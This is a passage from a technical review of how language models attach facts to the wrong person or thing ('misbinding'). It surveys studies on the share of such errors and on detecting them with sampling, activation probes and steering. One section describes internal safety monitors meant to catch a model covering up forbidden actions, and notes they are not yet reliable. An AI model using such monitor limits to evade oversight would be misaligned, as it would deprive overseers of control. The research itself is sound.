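If a well-calibrated model lacks a fact that follows no pattern, it should spread its guesses over all the plausible values, as DeepSeek-V3 seemed to do with birthdays. If the fact does follow a pattern, the guesses should follow it too, so a wrong birthplace should usually be a large city in the right country.

Some guesses will not be real attributes of anything. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. The chatbots gave three different wrong titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, and two of the answers named Harvard and MIT instead of Carnegie Mellon. One title, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", fits his field and is only a few words away from the real one. If nobody ever wrote a dissertation with that title,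 the title cannot be a misbinding. Harvard might be a misbinding if the model took it from another researcher, but it is at least as likely to be a guess.

The other two parts of the rival account don't conflict with misbinding, because neither predicts which value a model will state. Rewarding guesses encourages a model to state its best candidate, wherever that candidate came from. Known-entity features predict only which questions will go wrong, namely those about obscure details of familiar people.

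The real conflict is between misbinding and missing knowledge. They agree that rare facts should be the most error-prone, since a model may never have learned a rare fact and a more common one can also overshadow it. Other observations would separate them better:

| Observation | If the model lacks the fact and guesses | If the model has misbound the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asking many times | Answers vary, unless one value is far more plausible than the rest | The same entity's attribute keeps coming back |
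| Rewording the question | The right answer appears no more often than a lucky guess | The right answer sometimes appears |
| Putting the right answer in the prompt | The error should disappear | The error may remain if the prompt contains competing facts |
| Training the model on more people with similar names | Little change | More errors |

On these criteria, missing knowledge explains the birthday example well. It doesn't explain the errors on invented codes and updated lists well, because the right value was in the prompt or the model could produce it under other conditions. The Battle summary is also hard to explain as a gap in knowledge, since the details about both men were accurate.

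#### Borrowing from a similar entity

A model can also lack a fact and fill the gap with an attribute of someone similar. Suppose that the toy memory has learned that Martha Kellen was born in Oslo and Bob in Rome, but nothing about Marta Kellin. Marta's code overlaps with Martha's by 0.4 and with Bob's by 0.1. Asked about Marta, the memory retrieves

0.4 × Oslo + 0.1 × Rome

Oslo is the strongest candidate, but it is much weaker than the 1.0 that a stored fact about Marta would produce. A model that answers only when the strongest candidate is above 0.5 will output "I don't know", while one with a threshold of 0.3 will output "Oslo". The similar name may also help trigger the known-entity features, so that the model's confidence to answer, as well as the city, comes from Martha.

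Something like this seems to have happened in a minority of the tests by Liang and colleagues, where a model was asked about an identifier it had never seen and its output moved towards the code of a similar one. The error about Marta still counts as a misbinding, but the model did not mix up two birthplaces, because it only ever had one. The human equivalent is a viewer who misses the colour of one letter and reports the colour of the letter beside it.

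Missing knowledge, a readiness to guess and similarity between names all contribute to this error, but removing each one has a different effect. If the model had learned Marta's birthplace, it would have answered correctly. With a higher threshold for answering, it would have said that it didn't know. If the two names had been less alike but the model had still guessed, it would have named a different wrong city.

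## What share of factual errors are misbindings?

No published study appears to have measured this share directly. To do so, researchers would need to collect ordinary errors, trace each wrong attribute to a particular entity or relation, and subtract the matches expected from guessing. Existing studies sort errors in other ways, such as by whether changing one word would fix them, so their counts can at best set limits on the share.

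Liang (2026), in *HART*, came closest to a direct count of misbindings by labelling false passages in long answers by cause. The label "entity mismatch" covers 12.3% of the false passages from Qwen2.5-7B and 10.9% of those from Mistral-Small-24B. "Fabrication heuristic" covers 84% for both models. Liang lists these labels without defining them. Language models first labelled each passage, and people then checked the results in batches.

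The labels are also based only on the text, because nobody examined the internals of the two models. If a model attributes an obscure colleague's college to a politician, the error will probably look like a fabrication. A guess may look like a mismatch if a famous colleague happened to attend the college the model named. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 11% to 12%.

Other classifications don't count misbindings separately. *HAD* (2025) puts confusion between individuals in the same category as omitted details and reversed causes and effects. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on questions about supplied documents and classified nearly all the errors as "miscellaneous".

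Belikova and Rykov (2026) explain in *Mycelium* that figures from different studies are also hard to compare. If a model writes that Obama was born in Scranton in 1942, that is one error if a study counts false sentences and two if it counts false claims. In an example they give, the same output from an error detector scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether annotators marked characters, words, entities or sentences.

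### Errors that one change would fix

Most misbindings about a single fact can be corrected by replacing one name, place or date. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) counted errors of this kind in 600 answers, which they collected by putting 200 questions to ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2. They trained students to mark every false or unverifiable statement. Overall, 48.3% of the errors needed only one entity changed, and 14.1% involved something that did not exist.

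The first figure is a loose upper bound on the share of misbindings. One of the examples gives Lionel Messi's birthday as 12 June instead of 24 June. Millions of people were born on 12 June, but nothing suggests that a model making this error took the date from one of them.

Some misbindings may also fall outside the 48.3%. If a model credited Messi with several seasons of another player's career, annotators might mark whole sentences as false, a category that made up another 18.1% of errors. The two annotators of each answer agreed on the exact type of error only 60.3% of the time. The total also includes opinions, which are not factual errors, and leaving them out would raise the one-entity share for the larger Llama model from 55.7% to about 59%.

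The larger Llama model made proportionally more one-entity errors than the smaller one (55.7% against 48.6%) and fewer inventions (9.5% against 17.4%). It may have produced fewer inventions because it had learned more real names. But two models from 2023 are not enough to establish a trend.

In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) asked one Arabic-language model 4,000 questions about Islam, history, science and geography, and experts marked 2,419 errors in its answers. Of these, 58.9% gave a wrong value, such as a name, date or number. Another 27.4% relied on the wrong evidence, such as a verse that did not support the claim, and 11.1% were inventions. Wrong values made up 92.6% of errors in science, but wrong evidence made up 60.9% of errors about Islam.

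One answer named Moses instead of Noah as the prophet who built ships. People make the same substitution in the trick question about the ark, but here the question had not mentioned Moses. Bekhouche and colleagues use this answer as an example of "wrong evidence" because it also cited the wrong verses. A likely misbinding can therefore fall outside the "wrong value" category. Adding the two categories gives an upper bound of about 86% on the share of misbindings, which is too high to be of much use.

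More labelling of this kind may not help much. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) extended the scheme of Mishra and colleagues to 30 languages and concluded that both people and models find the error types hard to tell apart. In the human-labelled data, 22% of the errors were one-entity errors, but the researchers had used GPT-4 to insert the errors, so this figure doesn't measure how often one-entity errors occur naturally.

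### Errors that depend on the subject's name

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by what happened inside the model. They gave Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

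Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the probabilities before blocking (P) with those after (Q):

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and the sums run over all possible next tokens. Suppose the model gives "Chicago" 80% and everything else 20%, and blocking swaps these figures. Treating everything else as a single outcome, the divergence is about 0.28. It would be 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the two sets of predictions had no tokens in common.

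If blocking changed the predictions for a wrong answer by more than the average change for correct answers, Cheang and colleagues called the error an associated hallucination, meaning that it relied on something the model had learned about the subject. They called the rest unassociated. Associated hallucinations made up 1,406 of Llama's 8,787 errors (16%) and 1,284 of Mistral's 8,939 (14%).

These shares depend on the cut-off. Many correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, although the model presumably used the subject's name to produce them. With a lower cut-off, more errors would have counted as associated.

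#### Are associated errors misbindings?

Many associated errors are probably misbindings, but mainly ones that confuse two relations. The paper's main example, the answer that Obama was born in Chicago, involves no second entity.

A model can rely on the name without misbinding, such as by confusing Marta with Martha or by guessing Oslo because a name sounds Norwegian. Some misbindings may also be among the unassociated errors. For example, the other words in a question can trigger a well-known answer whoever the subject is. The true share of misbindings could therefore be higher or lower than 16%.

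There is some evidence that associated errors are more than guesses. When the model made these errors, it concentrated its probability on a few answers, as it did when it was right. For unassociated errors, it spread its probability over many answers, as we would expect if it lacked the fact.

The share also rises steeply with how well known the subject is. Cheang and colleagues divided subjects into three groups by their Wikipedia page views:

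| Llama 3 8B's answers | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |
| Associated errors as a share of all errors | about 1% | about 29% |

The overall figure of 16% therefore depends partly on how many obscure subjects were in the test. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated errors will be a larger share of the errors they see.

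#### Detection and refusal

Associated errors were much harder to detect than unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained probes to separate wrong answers from right ones and scored them by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probe on Llama scored 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.69 for associated ones. The model's probability for its answer scored 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49, about chance, for associated ones.

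Training Llama to refuse gave a similar result. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, along with correct answers it was meant to keep, it refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as for questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). When it was trained on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors.

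### Errors that rewording can fix

Rewording a question can help to rule out missing knowledge. The test by Kim and colleagues separates semantic illusions, which some variant corrects, from confabulations in their narrow sense. They applied it to wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on two sets of factual questions, using about ten rewordings of each:

| Type of wrong answer | Without an invitation to express doubt | With an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain |
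|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Once the instructions allowed the models to admit uncertainty, they did so on most of the questions that no rewording had led them to answer correctly. This suggests that the models had been guessing instead of expressing doubt, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account.

The share of semantic illusions barely changed because the labelling rules count an error as a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under even one wording, even if it expresses doubt under every other. The figures therefore don't show that models are more confident in semantic illusions than in other errors.

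Some of the 62% may be lucky guesses. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time would have a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten independent attempts. For a typical semantic illusion, the models gave the right answer to only 13% to 17% of the 30 rewordings in the full set, which means many of these facts were hard to retrieve, if the models had stored them at all.

The 62% is not a firm ceiling on misbindings either. If a common fact outweighs a rarer one under every wording, the error counts as a confabulation even though the model has stored both facts. The semantic illusions also include errors unrelated to binding, such as misreading the question.

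#### Was the right fact in the training text?

Another way to check for missing knowledge is to search a model's training text. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) did this for false claims about which colleges US senators had attended. When Llama models made these claims, a large public collection of web text often contained the correct college.

This makes it less likely that the models had never seen the fact, but it doesn't show where the wrong college came from. The questions asked whether any senator from a particular state had attended a named college, and the right answer was always no. A model that wrongly said yes could have taken the college from the question itself, without confusing a senator with anyone else.

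Ravichander and colleagues also searched the training text, or a likely substitute for it, for the names of non-existent software packages in models' programming advice. Depending on the model, between 38% and 72% of the names appeared there. Some were real names used in the wrong role, such as the name of a function inside another package or of a file in somebody's own project. These could be misbindings between relations, but names as generic as "my_class" would appear in almost any large collection of code.

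### Facts in the prompt

The clearest figures on swaps between entities come from a study of people who share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. It gave models five retrieved passages for each name and asked for a biography. On average, the five passages described about 2.2 different people.

One biography said Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to a figure in American football. A widely used measure called FActScore checks each claim separately, so it gave the biography a perfect score. Chiang and Lee proposed a stricter version, D-FActScore, which groups claims a reader would take to be about one person and checks them against the same Wikipedia page.

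Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. The gap between the two scores consists of claims that are true of a namesake but false of the person described. Dividing it by all the false claims gives the last column:

| Model | Claims true of someone with the name | Claims true of the person described | Share of false claims that were true of a namesake |
|---|---|---|---|
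| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 78% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 76% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 52% |

In this setting, misbindings made up most of the errors. Coincidence is unlikely to explain them, because the prompt contained the passages from which the models took the wrong details. The passages' titles often included labels such as "swimmer", which the models could have used to tell the people apart.

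These may not be illusory conjunctions in the strict sense because, as in the Battle summary, a model may have treated two people as one from the start. Llama's biographies drew on 1.7 people on average but almost always read as if they were about one. ChatGPT's biographies drew on 2.3 people on average and described 2.2 recognisably different ones, so it usually kept them separate. The prompt may have encouraged merging, since it asked for a biography of "the person" and each of its examples described only one.

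Chiang and Lee chose the names because they were ambiguous, and the models date from 2023. The figures show the makeup of errors when names are shared, but not how often people ask about such names. The synthetic lists described earlier have a similar limit because their designers built them to make values compete.

Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 false statements that the better-performing models made when summarizing news articles. They found that 83% came from mishandling the article and 17% from adding outside facts. The 83% would include attributes moved from one person in the article to another, but also wrong verbs and misread pronouns. They did not count the moved attributes separately.

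### False citations

A citation joins authors, a title, a venue and often an identifying number, so a model can misbind it in several ways, and the result is easy to check against a database. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 false citations from 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, by their most prominent feature. Of these, 66 were entirely invented, 27 mixed real and false details, and 4 used the identifier of an unrelated paper. The other 3 contained unfilled placeholders or a plausible title that did not exist.

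Some of the mixed citations look like misbindings. One listed a group of authors who had published together in 2020 but gave the wrong title, volume and page numbers. Another named a real paper but left out two of its authors, added someone else and gave the wrong conference.

Ansari also noted, as a secondary feature, that 29 citations had an unrelated paper's identifier. Many of these citations were otherwise invented. They are weak evidence of misbinding because the preprint server arXiv numbers its papers in sequence, so a made-up number in the usual range will almost always belong to some paper.

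Ansari alone coded the citations, which the detection company GPTZero had found. At least one may not have been a new error, because an early version of another paper contained the same false citation. A model could have learned it from there and reproduced it accurately.

A second study, *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), confirmed that 30 references in papers on computing education were false and found a different mix of errors. Thirteen were entirely invented, and 17 combined a real title with wrong authors, although 7 of these included at least one correct author. One of the 17 attributed a real paper to three prominent researchers in the field who had not written it. The model may have taken their names from their own papers, but prominent names are also its most likely guess.

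Mixed references were more common here partly because nearly half of the candidates that Denny and colleagues checked by hand came from a search for references with a real title and authors that didn't match. Both studies would miss a citation that is correct in every detail but attached to a finding from a different paper. That would be a clear misbinding, but checking whether the cited paper exists wouldn't reveal it.

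### A range for each setting

The counts give a usable range in only one of the four settings:

| Setting | Share of errors that are misbindings | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| People who share a name, with pages about them in the prompt | 52% to 78% | Three models from 2023, tested on names chosen for their ambiguity |
| Summaries of a news article | Up to 83%, with no known minimum | No count of swaps within the article |
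| Learned facts | Probably no more than about half, with no known minimum | No tracing of wrong attributes to their source |
| False citations | Up to 31% in one sample and 57% in the other, with no known minimum | Samples that depend on how researchers searched |

For learned facts, the figures closest to a measurement come from two studies. Liang labelled 11% to 12% of errors as entity mismatches, and Cheang and colleagues traced 14% to 16% to the subject's name. If the two sets of errors did not overlap, they would add up to 25% to 30%, which is a reasonable guess at the share but not a measurement. Neither study corrected for guessing, so the true share could be much lower.

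To calculate an overall share, we would need to know how often each setting occurs. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) gives a rough idea, based on 800 exchanges from real conversations with 25 models. Of the 251 answers that contained hallucinations, 157 (63%) conflicted with facts about the world, and the other 94 conflicted with the user's input or the rest of the conversation.

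If we generously apply the 48% ceiling from Mishra and colleagues to the first group and the 83% ceiling from summaries to the second, the overall ceiling is about 61%. The counts therefore don't rule out the strong claim that most factual errors are misbindings, but it would be true only if nearly every error with the right form were a misbinding.

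## Can monitoring catch a misbinding?

Misbindings show few signs of error. The entity and the attribute are both familiar, so the statement may not look odd. If one pairing overshadows another, the model may make the same mistake every time. A program that checks claims one at a time can also approve a biography that mixes up two people with the same name, as FActScore did with Dick Hanley's.

### Asking the same question several times

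A common way to detect errors is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and see whether its answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a version that compares meanings instead of wordings. It draws ten answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple formula:

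H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. Suppose we ask a model ten times where Ann lives. If it answers Rome five times, Paris three times and Oslo twice, the entropy is about 1.03. If it answers Rome all ten times, the entropy is 0, whether or not Ann lives there.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models and five sets of questions. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer. They designed it to catch only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite, errors that persist under every variation. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

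Semantic entropy should catch a misbinding when the right and wrong attributes have similar probabilities, and miss it when the wrong one is much more probable. For example, if a model gives Rome, the wrong answer, a probability of 55% and Paris 45%, ten sampled answers will almost certainly include both cities, and semantic entropy will flag the question. If Rome has 99%, all ten answers will be Rome about 90% of the time.

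#### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much detectors suffer when a model repeats its mistake. They took each model's top answer and 15 further samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. The ranges below cover four models with 7 to 14 billion weights and two sets of questions, one on trivia and one on science:

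| Detector | AUROC on errors that varied | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| The model's probability for its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

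Semantic entropy often did worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors. These errors by definition never vary, while correct answers sometimes do, so the method rated the errors as less likely to be wrong than correct answers. The probe's performance dropped less because it does not depend on disagreement among answers.

The second model helped because different models seldom make the same mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model may help less with overshadowed facts, since models trained on similar text could all favour the same common answer. Tan and colleagues did not investigate what caused the errors, so nobody knows how many were misbindings.

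Self-consistent errors are a minority, at least in small models. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave the same answer in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations. But Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The remaining errors in larger models are therefore harder to detect by comparing repeated answers.

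A high semantic entropy score shows only that the model is uncertain. As *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out, it doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to route information correctly. Semantic entropy should also catch guesses more reliably than misbindings, because a guessing model tends to spread its answers over many values. Cheang and colleagues likewise found that associated errors, which relied on the subject's name, were much harder to detect than the other errors they studied.

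Filtering can therefore change which errors users see. Suppose 30 of 100 errors are misbindings and the other 70 are guesses, and a detector catches 80% of the guesses but only 40% of the misbindings. It misses 14 guesses and 18 misbindings, so misbindings rise from 30% of all errors to 56% of the errors users see.

### Reading the pairings inside the model

A more direct approach is to read from a model's activations which attribute it has tied to which entity. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces propositional probes that do this. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", a probe should output WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

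Training a separate probe for every possible statement would be impractical, since 50 names and 50 jobs already allow 2,500 pairs. Feng and colleagues instead read the parts first and then join them:

1. Simple probes scan each position in the text for a name, country, job or food.
2. For each country, job or food, the program finds the name whose binding tag matches best.

The second step requires knowing where the model stores its tags. Feng and colleagues took a prompt about two people and the countries they lived in. They moved both people's tags to the midpoint between them and did the same for the countries' tags. After that, the model matched people to countries only at chance. They then calculated which small changes to a name's vector and a country's vector would together restore the right answer. Fifty of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the pairing. Swapping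 the contents of these dimensions between two people made the model swap their countries.

The probes were trained on template sentences about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food, then tested on short stories and Spanish translations, using the model Tulu 2 13B. The overlap score is the number of facts that appear in both the probe's output and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If a probe swaps the two people's jobs but gets everything else right, four facts appear in both lists and eight appear in at least one, so the score is 0.5.

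| Text | Overlap, probe | Overlap, asking the model | All six facts right, probe | All six facts right, asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% | 100% |
| Short stories | 0.90 | 0.98 | 55% | 93% |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 | 26% | 40% |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.99 | 0.49 | 98% | 7% |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.68 | 0.00 | 9% | 0% |

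Asking the model worked at least as well as probing its activations, unless an instruction or extra training made it answer wrongly. In those cases the probe was more useful, because the activations often still contained the correct pairings. But these wrong answers did not come from confusing one person with another, so they don't show how well the probe would detect an ordinary misbinding.

A propositional probe should detect errors in retrieving a binding but not errors in storing it. If the model has given Rome the tag that belongs to Ann, the probe will output that Ann lives in Rome, which matches the model's wrong answer. Something similar may have happened in a test of gender stereotypes, where the text stated the genders of two people with different jobs. The probe was less biased than the model's answers, but it was still more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype. Feng and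 colleagues concluded that bias affects the binding itself as well as the answer.

The probe also has trouble with more than two people. In a text about three, the tags it read for the second and third were not clearly different, and Feng and colleagues thought the method might be too noisy for such texts. This is a serious limit because models are most likely to confuse entities when there are many of them.

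*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses this method as a way to get from reading single concepts to reading whole statements. Exchanging the tags also partly answers the usual objection to probes, because it shows that the model uses the information they read.

A monitor also can't detect a pairing that the model has not yet computed. The model that Tang and colleagues probed seemed to gather information about a box only after a question mentioned it, so a monitor may find little information about Box 2 in the activations from a question about Box 1.

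### Comparing a probe with the model's answer

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested whether a probe can catch binding errors that models make without tampering. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens and then asked which action word went with one of the nouns. The researchers drew new pairs for each prompt, so a model could not answer from learned facts.

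They tested 16 public models with 410 million to 14 billion weights. For each model, they ran three rounds of 600 prompts. They used a third of the prompts to train the probe, a third to choose which layer to read, and a third to test the probe.

When a model answered wrongly, the probe still gave the right obligation about 32% of the time, 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight at random. Ravulapalli and colleagues call these cases legible failures, because the probe can read the correct pairing even though the model outputs something else. The probe was also wrong on the other two thirds of the errors.

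A probe might score well by detecting which words were in the prompt, without detecting how they were paired. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. The probe gave the correct noun's obligation about half the time. A probe that detected only the presence or recency of words would have scored 12.5%.

Results varied widely between models. The probe was right on 65% of OPT-1.3B's errors but only 8% of those made by Pythia-410M, the weakest model. It tended to do better on the errors of more accurate models. The two best models made too few errors to measure, about 4 and 11 in each test of 200 prompts, so the 32% comes from models that got at most 69% of the questions right. In a separate replication with four pairs and no random tokens, probes on eight models were right on 47% to 80% of errors, compared with 25% for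 random guessing.

Some of these errors may not be misbindings. The probe and the model chose from 25 obligations, only eight of which were in the prompt, and the main figures include every wrong choice, even an obligation that belonged to nobody in the prompt.

#### How much does the comparison add?

Ravulapalli and colleagues turned the comparison into a score. It equals the probe's confidence if the probe and the model agree, and minus that confidence if they disagree. A confident disagreement therefore gives the lowest score. The table shows how much better this score separated right from wrong answers than three methods that need no probe:

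| Compared with | Gain in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Agreement among 16 sampled answers | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Entropy of the model's probabilities | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

The last interval includes zero, so the probe had no clear advantage over plain entropy, which is much simpler to compute. The entropy is calculated from the probabilities of the 25 obligations, before the model chooses one. It differs from semantic entropy, but the two should be similar when every answer is a single word with its own meaning. Longer answers would need a separate test.

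The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's own confidence. A probe can assign high confidence to the right obligation while the model outputs a different one, so the probe's confidence is little evidence about the model's answer unless one also checks whether the probe and the model agree.

The probe did particularly well on some models but not others, beating entropy by 0.18 on Pythia-1.4B and falling short by 0.13 on Pythia-410M. It also continued to beat the model's confidence, without retraining, when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the filler text or the number of distractions. That makes it more practical than a detector that needs retraining for every kind of text.

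#### When a later statement replaces a pairing

The probe worked much worse when a later instruction replaced an earlier pairing, or when a pairing applied only within a stated part of the text. On the errors models made in these tasks, the probe performed close to chance. Explaining the replacement rule in the prompt did not help; accuracy was 22% with the explanation and 25% without it.

This fits the evidence that models keep original pairings and work out changes only when a question requires it. It also means the probe is weakest on the most common error in the load tests, which was confusing a current value with an outdated one.

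### Does detecting an error help to correct it?

If a probe can read the right pairing, it may be possible to push the model towards it. Ravulapalli and colleagues first averaged the activations for each obligation. When the probe and the model disagreed, they changed the activation h at the end of the prompt to

h + 0.5 × |h| × u

where |h| is the length of h and u is a direction of length 1. It points from the average for the model's answer to the average for the probe's answer. The rest of the network then ran as usual. The method never used the correct answer, and it did nothing when the probe and the model agreed.

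In tests with six pairs and 256 tokens of distracting code, this raised the accuracy of all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32% to 75%, but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B improved only from 25% to 29%. Random directions of the same size corrected far fewer errors, so the disturbance alone does not explain the gain.

The correction also made 3% to 36% of the correct answers wrong, depending on the model, because the probe had misread them. Two nearly perfect models gained only 0.7 and 2 points.

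Ravulapalli and colleagues corrected only 18% of DeepSeek-Coder's errors even when they steered it towards the true answer instead of the probe's, so the probe's mistakes don't explain all the failures. In the replication, which used a fixed layer instead of choosing one for each model, steering corrected at most 19% of errors in the four models outside the Pythia family. A monitor may therefore detect the right pairing at a place in the model where changing it has little effect on the answer.

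The experiment is artificial, with single-word answers and prompts that contain random or code-like distractions. The method also needs access to the model's activations. Ravulapalli and colleagues suggest testing it next on software agents that read a name in a program and then edit the wrong thing.

#### Learned facts

Learned facts seem harder to correct. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked eight models 500 factual questions each in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, which was first published in March and later revised to fix an error in its measurements. For each wrong answer, they checked whether they could read the right one from the model's middle layers. They counted it as readable if its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions about the same relation.

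They used three methods to read the layers. The simplest converts an intermediate activation into word probabilities as if it were the final one, and it found a readable right answer in 23% to 42% of errors. A trained probe found one in 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of errors, so whether an answer counts as readable depends a lot on the method.

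Ruscio and Thompson then strengthened the right answer's signal in the final activation to the level typical of the model's correct answers. This made the model choose the right first token in 83% to 92% of failures, while random changes of the same size almost never did. However, applying the change requires knowing the right answer, so it can't serve as a correction method. Its success also doesn't show that the models already had the answer, because it worked slightly less often on errors with a readable right answer than on errors as a whole.

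Getting the first token right also did not guarantee a correct answer. After the change, the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38% of the failures. For example, a model pushed to begin with "John" can still continue with the wrong surname.

They also examined whether models wrongly answer with common words because of a general bias towards them. The average final activation favoured the wrong answer over the right one in 67% to 82% of failures, and this preference was linked to how common the words were. But removing the direction associated with word frequency corrected only 2% to 5% of failures. A bias towards common words may therefore contribute to errors such as overshadowing, but removing it does not give the right answer the support it lacks.

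Another test used questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. Copying an activation from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network, restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying an activation from a different question did so in at most 12%. Each model had only 18 to 45 of these pairs of runs, but the result suggests the failing runs lacked support for that particular fact.

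#### Detection without correction

Ravulapalli and colleagues describe two 2026 papers in which other groups could detect errors but not correct them. By their account, Roy and colleagues found that steering methods failed to correct hallucinations, and Basu and colleagues found much the same on a clinical task. Ravulapalli and colleagues think their own method may have done better partly because it aimed at a different answer for each prompt, rather than using one general direction for truth. They did not try it on the other groups' tasks, so the difference could also come from the tasks. In their list of six pairs, the right answer is always in the prompt and the probe has few alternatives to choose from.

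### The current state of internal monitors

Developers have growing reasons to monitor activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to understand models completely to safety work that could help within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes their outputs less informative.

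*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that turns activations directly into text and, unlike the probes described above, needs no labelled examples. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

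Lindsey's team mainly wants to catch unwanted behaviour that a model does not mention in its output, such as attempts to cover up a forbidden action. A factual swap differs because the model need not be hiding anything. A monitor that reads activations could expose the swap only if they still contained the correct pairing or some sign of conflict.

### Checks that need no access to activations

Most people who use a language model can't read its activations, so they have to check its sources, its prompt or its actions.

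#### Linking every claim to one entity

A summary about one person should draw all its claims from sources about that person. A checker could find the page that supports each claim, identify the person it describes, and flag the summary if the pages describe different people. D-FActScore already scores biographies in a similar way. Such a check would probably have caught the Battle summary, because the professor's biography and the prison sentence came from material about different men.

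The check depends on identifying people correctly. Middle names, dates of birth and professions can help, but the check will miss the error if it also treats two namesakes as one person. It also needs sources. If a model answers from memory with a single fact, the checker has no other claims to compare it with and has to look it up.

Farquhar and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no sources. They split GPT-4's biographies into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers. For Dick Hanley, this might reveal a problem if the model sometimes gives the swimmer's date of birth and sometimes the footballer's, but it would not if the model always gives the swimmer's.

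#### Restating pairings

Repeating the right pairing just before the question can help a model, as it did in the two-key task. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested a version in which the probe supplied the pairing, so nobody had to know the answer. This raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 percentage points across six models. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B improved from 28% to 69%, although steering had barely helped it in the other task.

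When the researchers inserted a false restatement in the same format, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points. Even the probe's restatements lowered one strong model's accuracy from 94% to 89%. Someone without access to activations could ask the model to list every person with their city before answering, much as the pointing models listed objects in an image. They would need to check the list against the text, since the model could make the same mistake there.

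#### Confirming the target before acting

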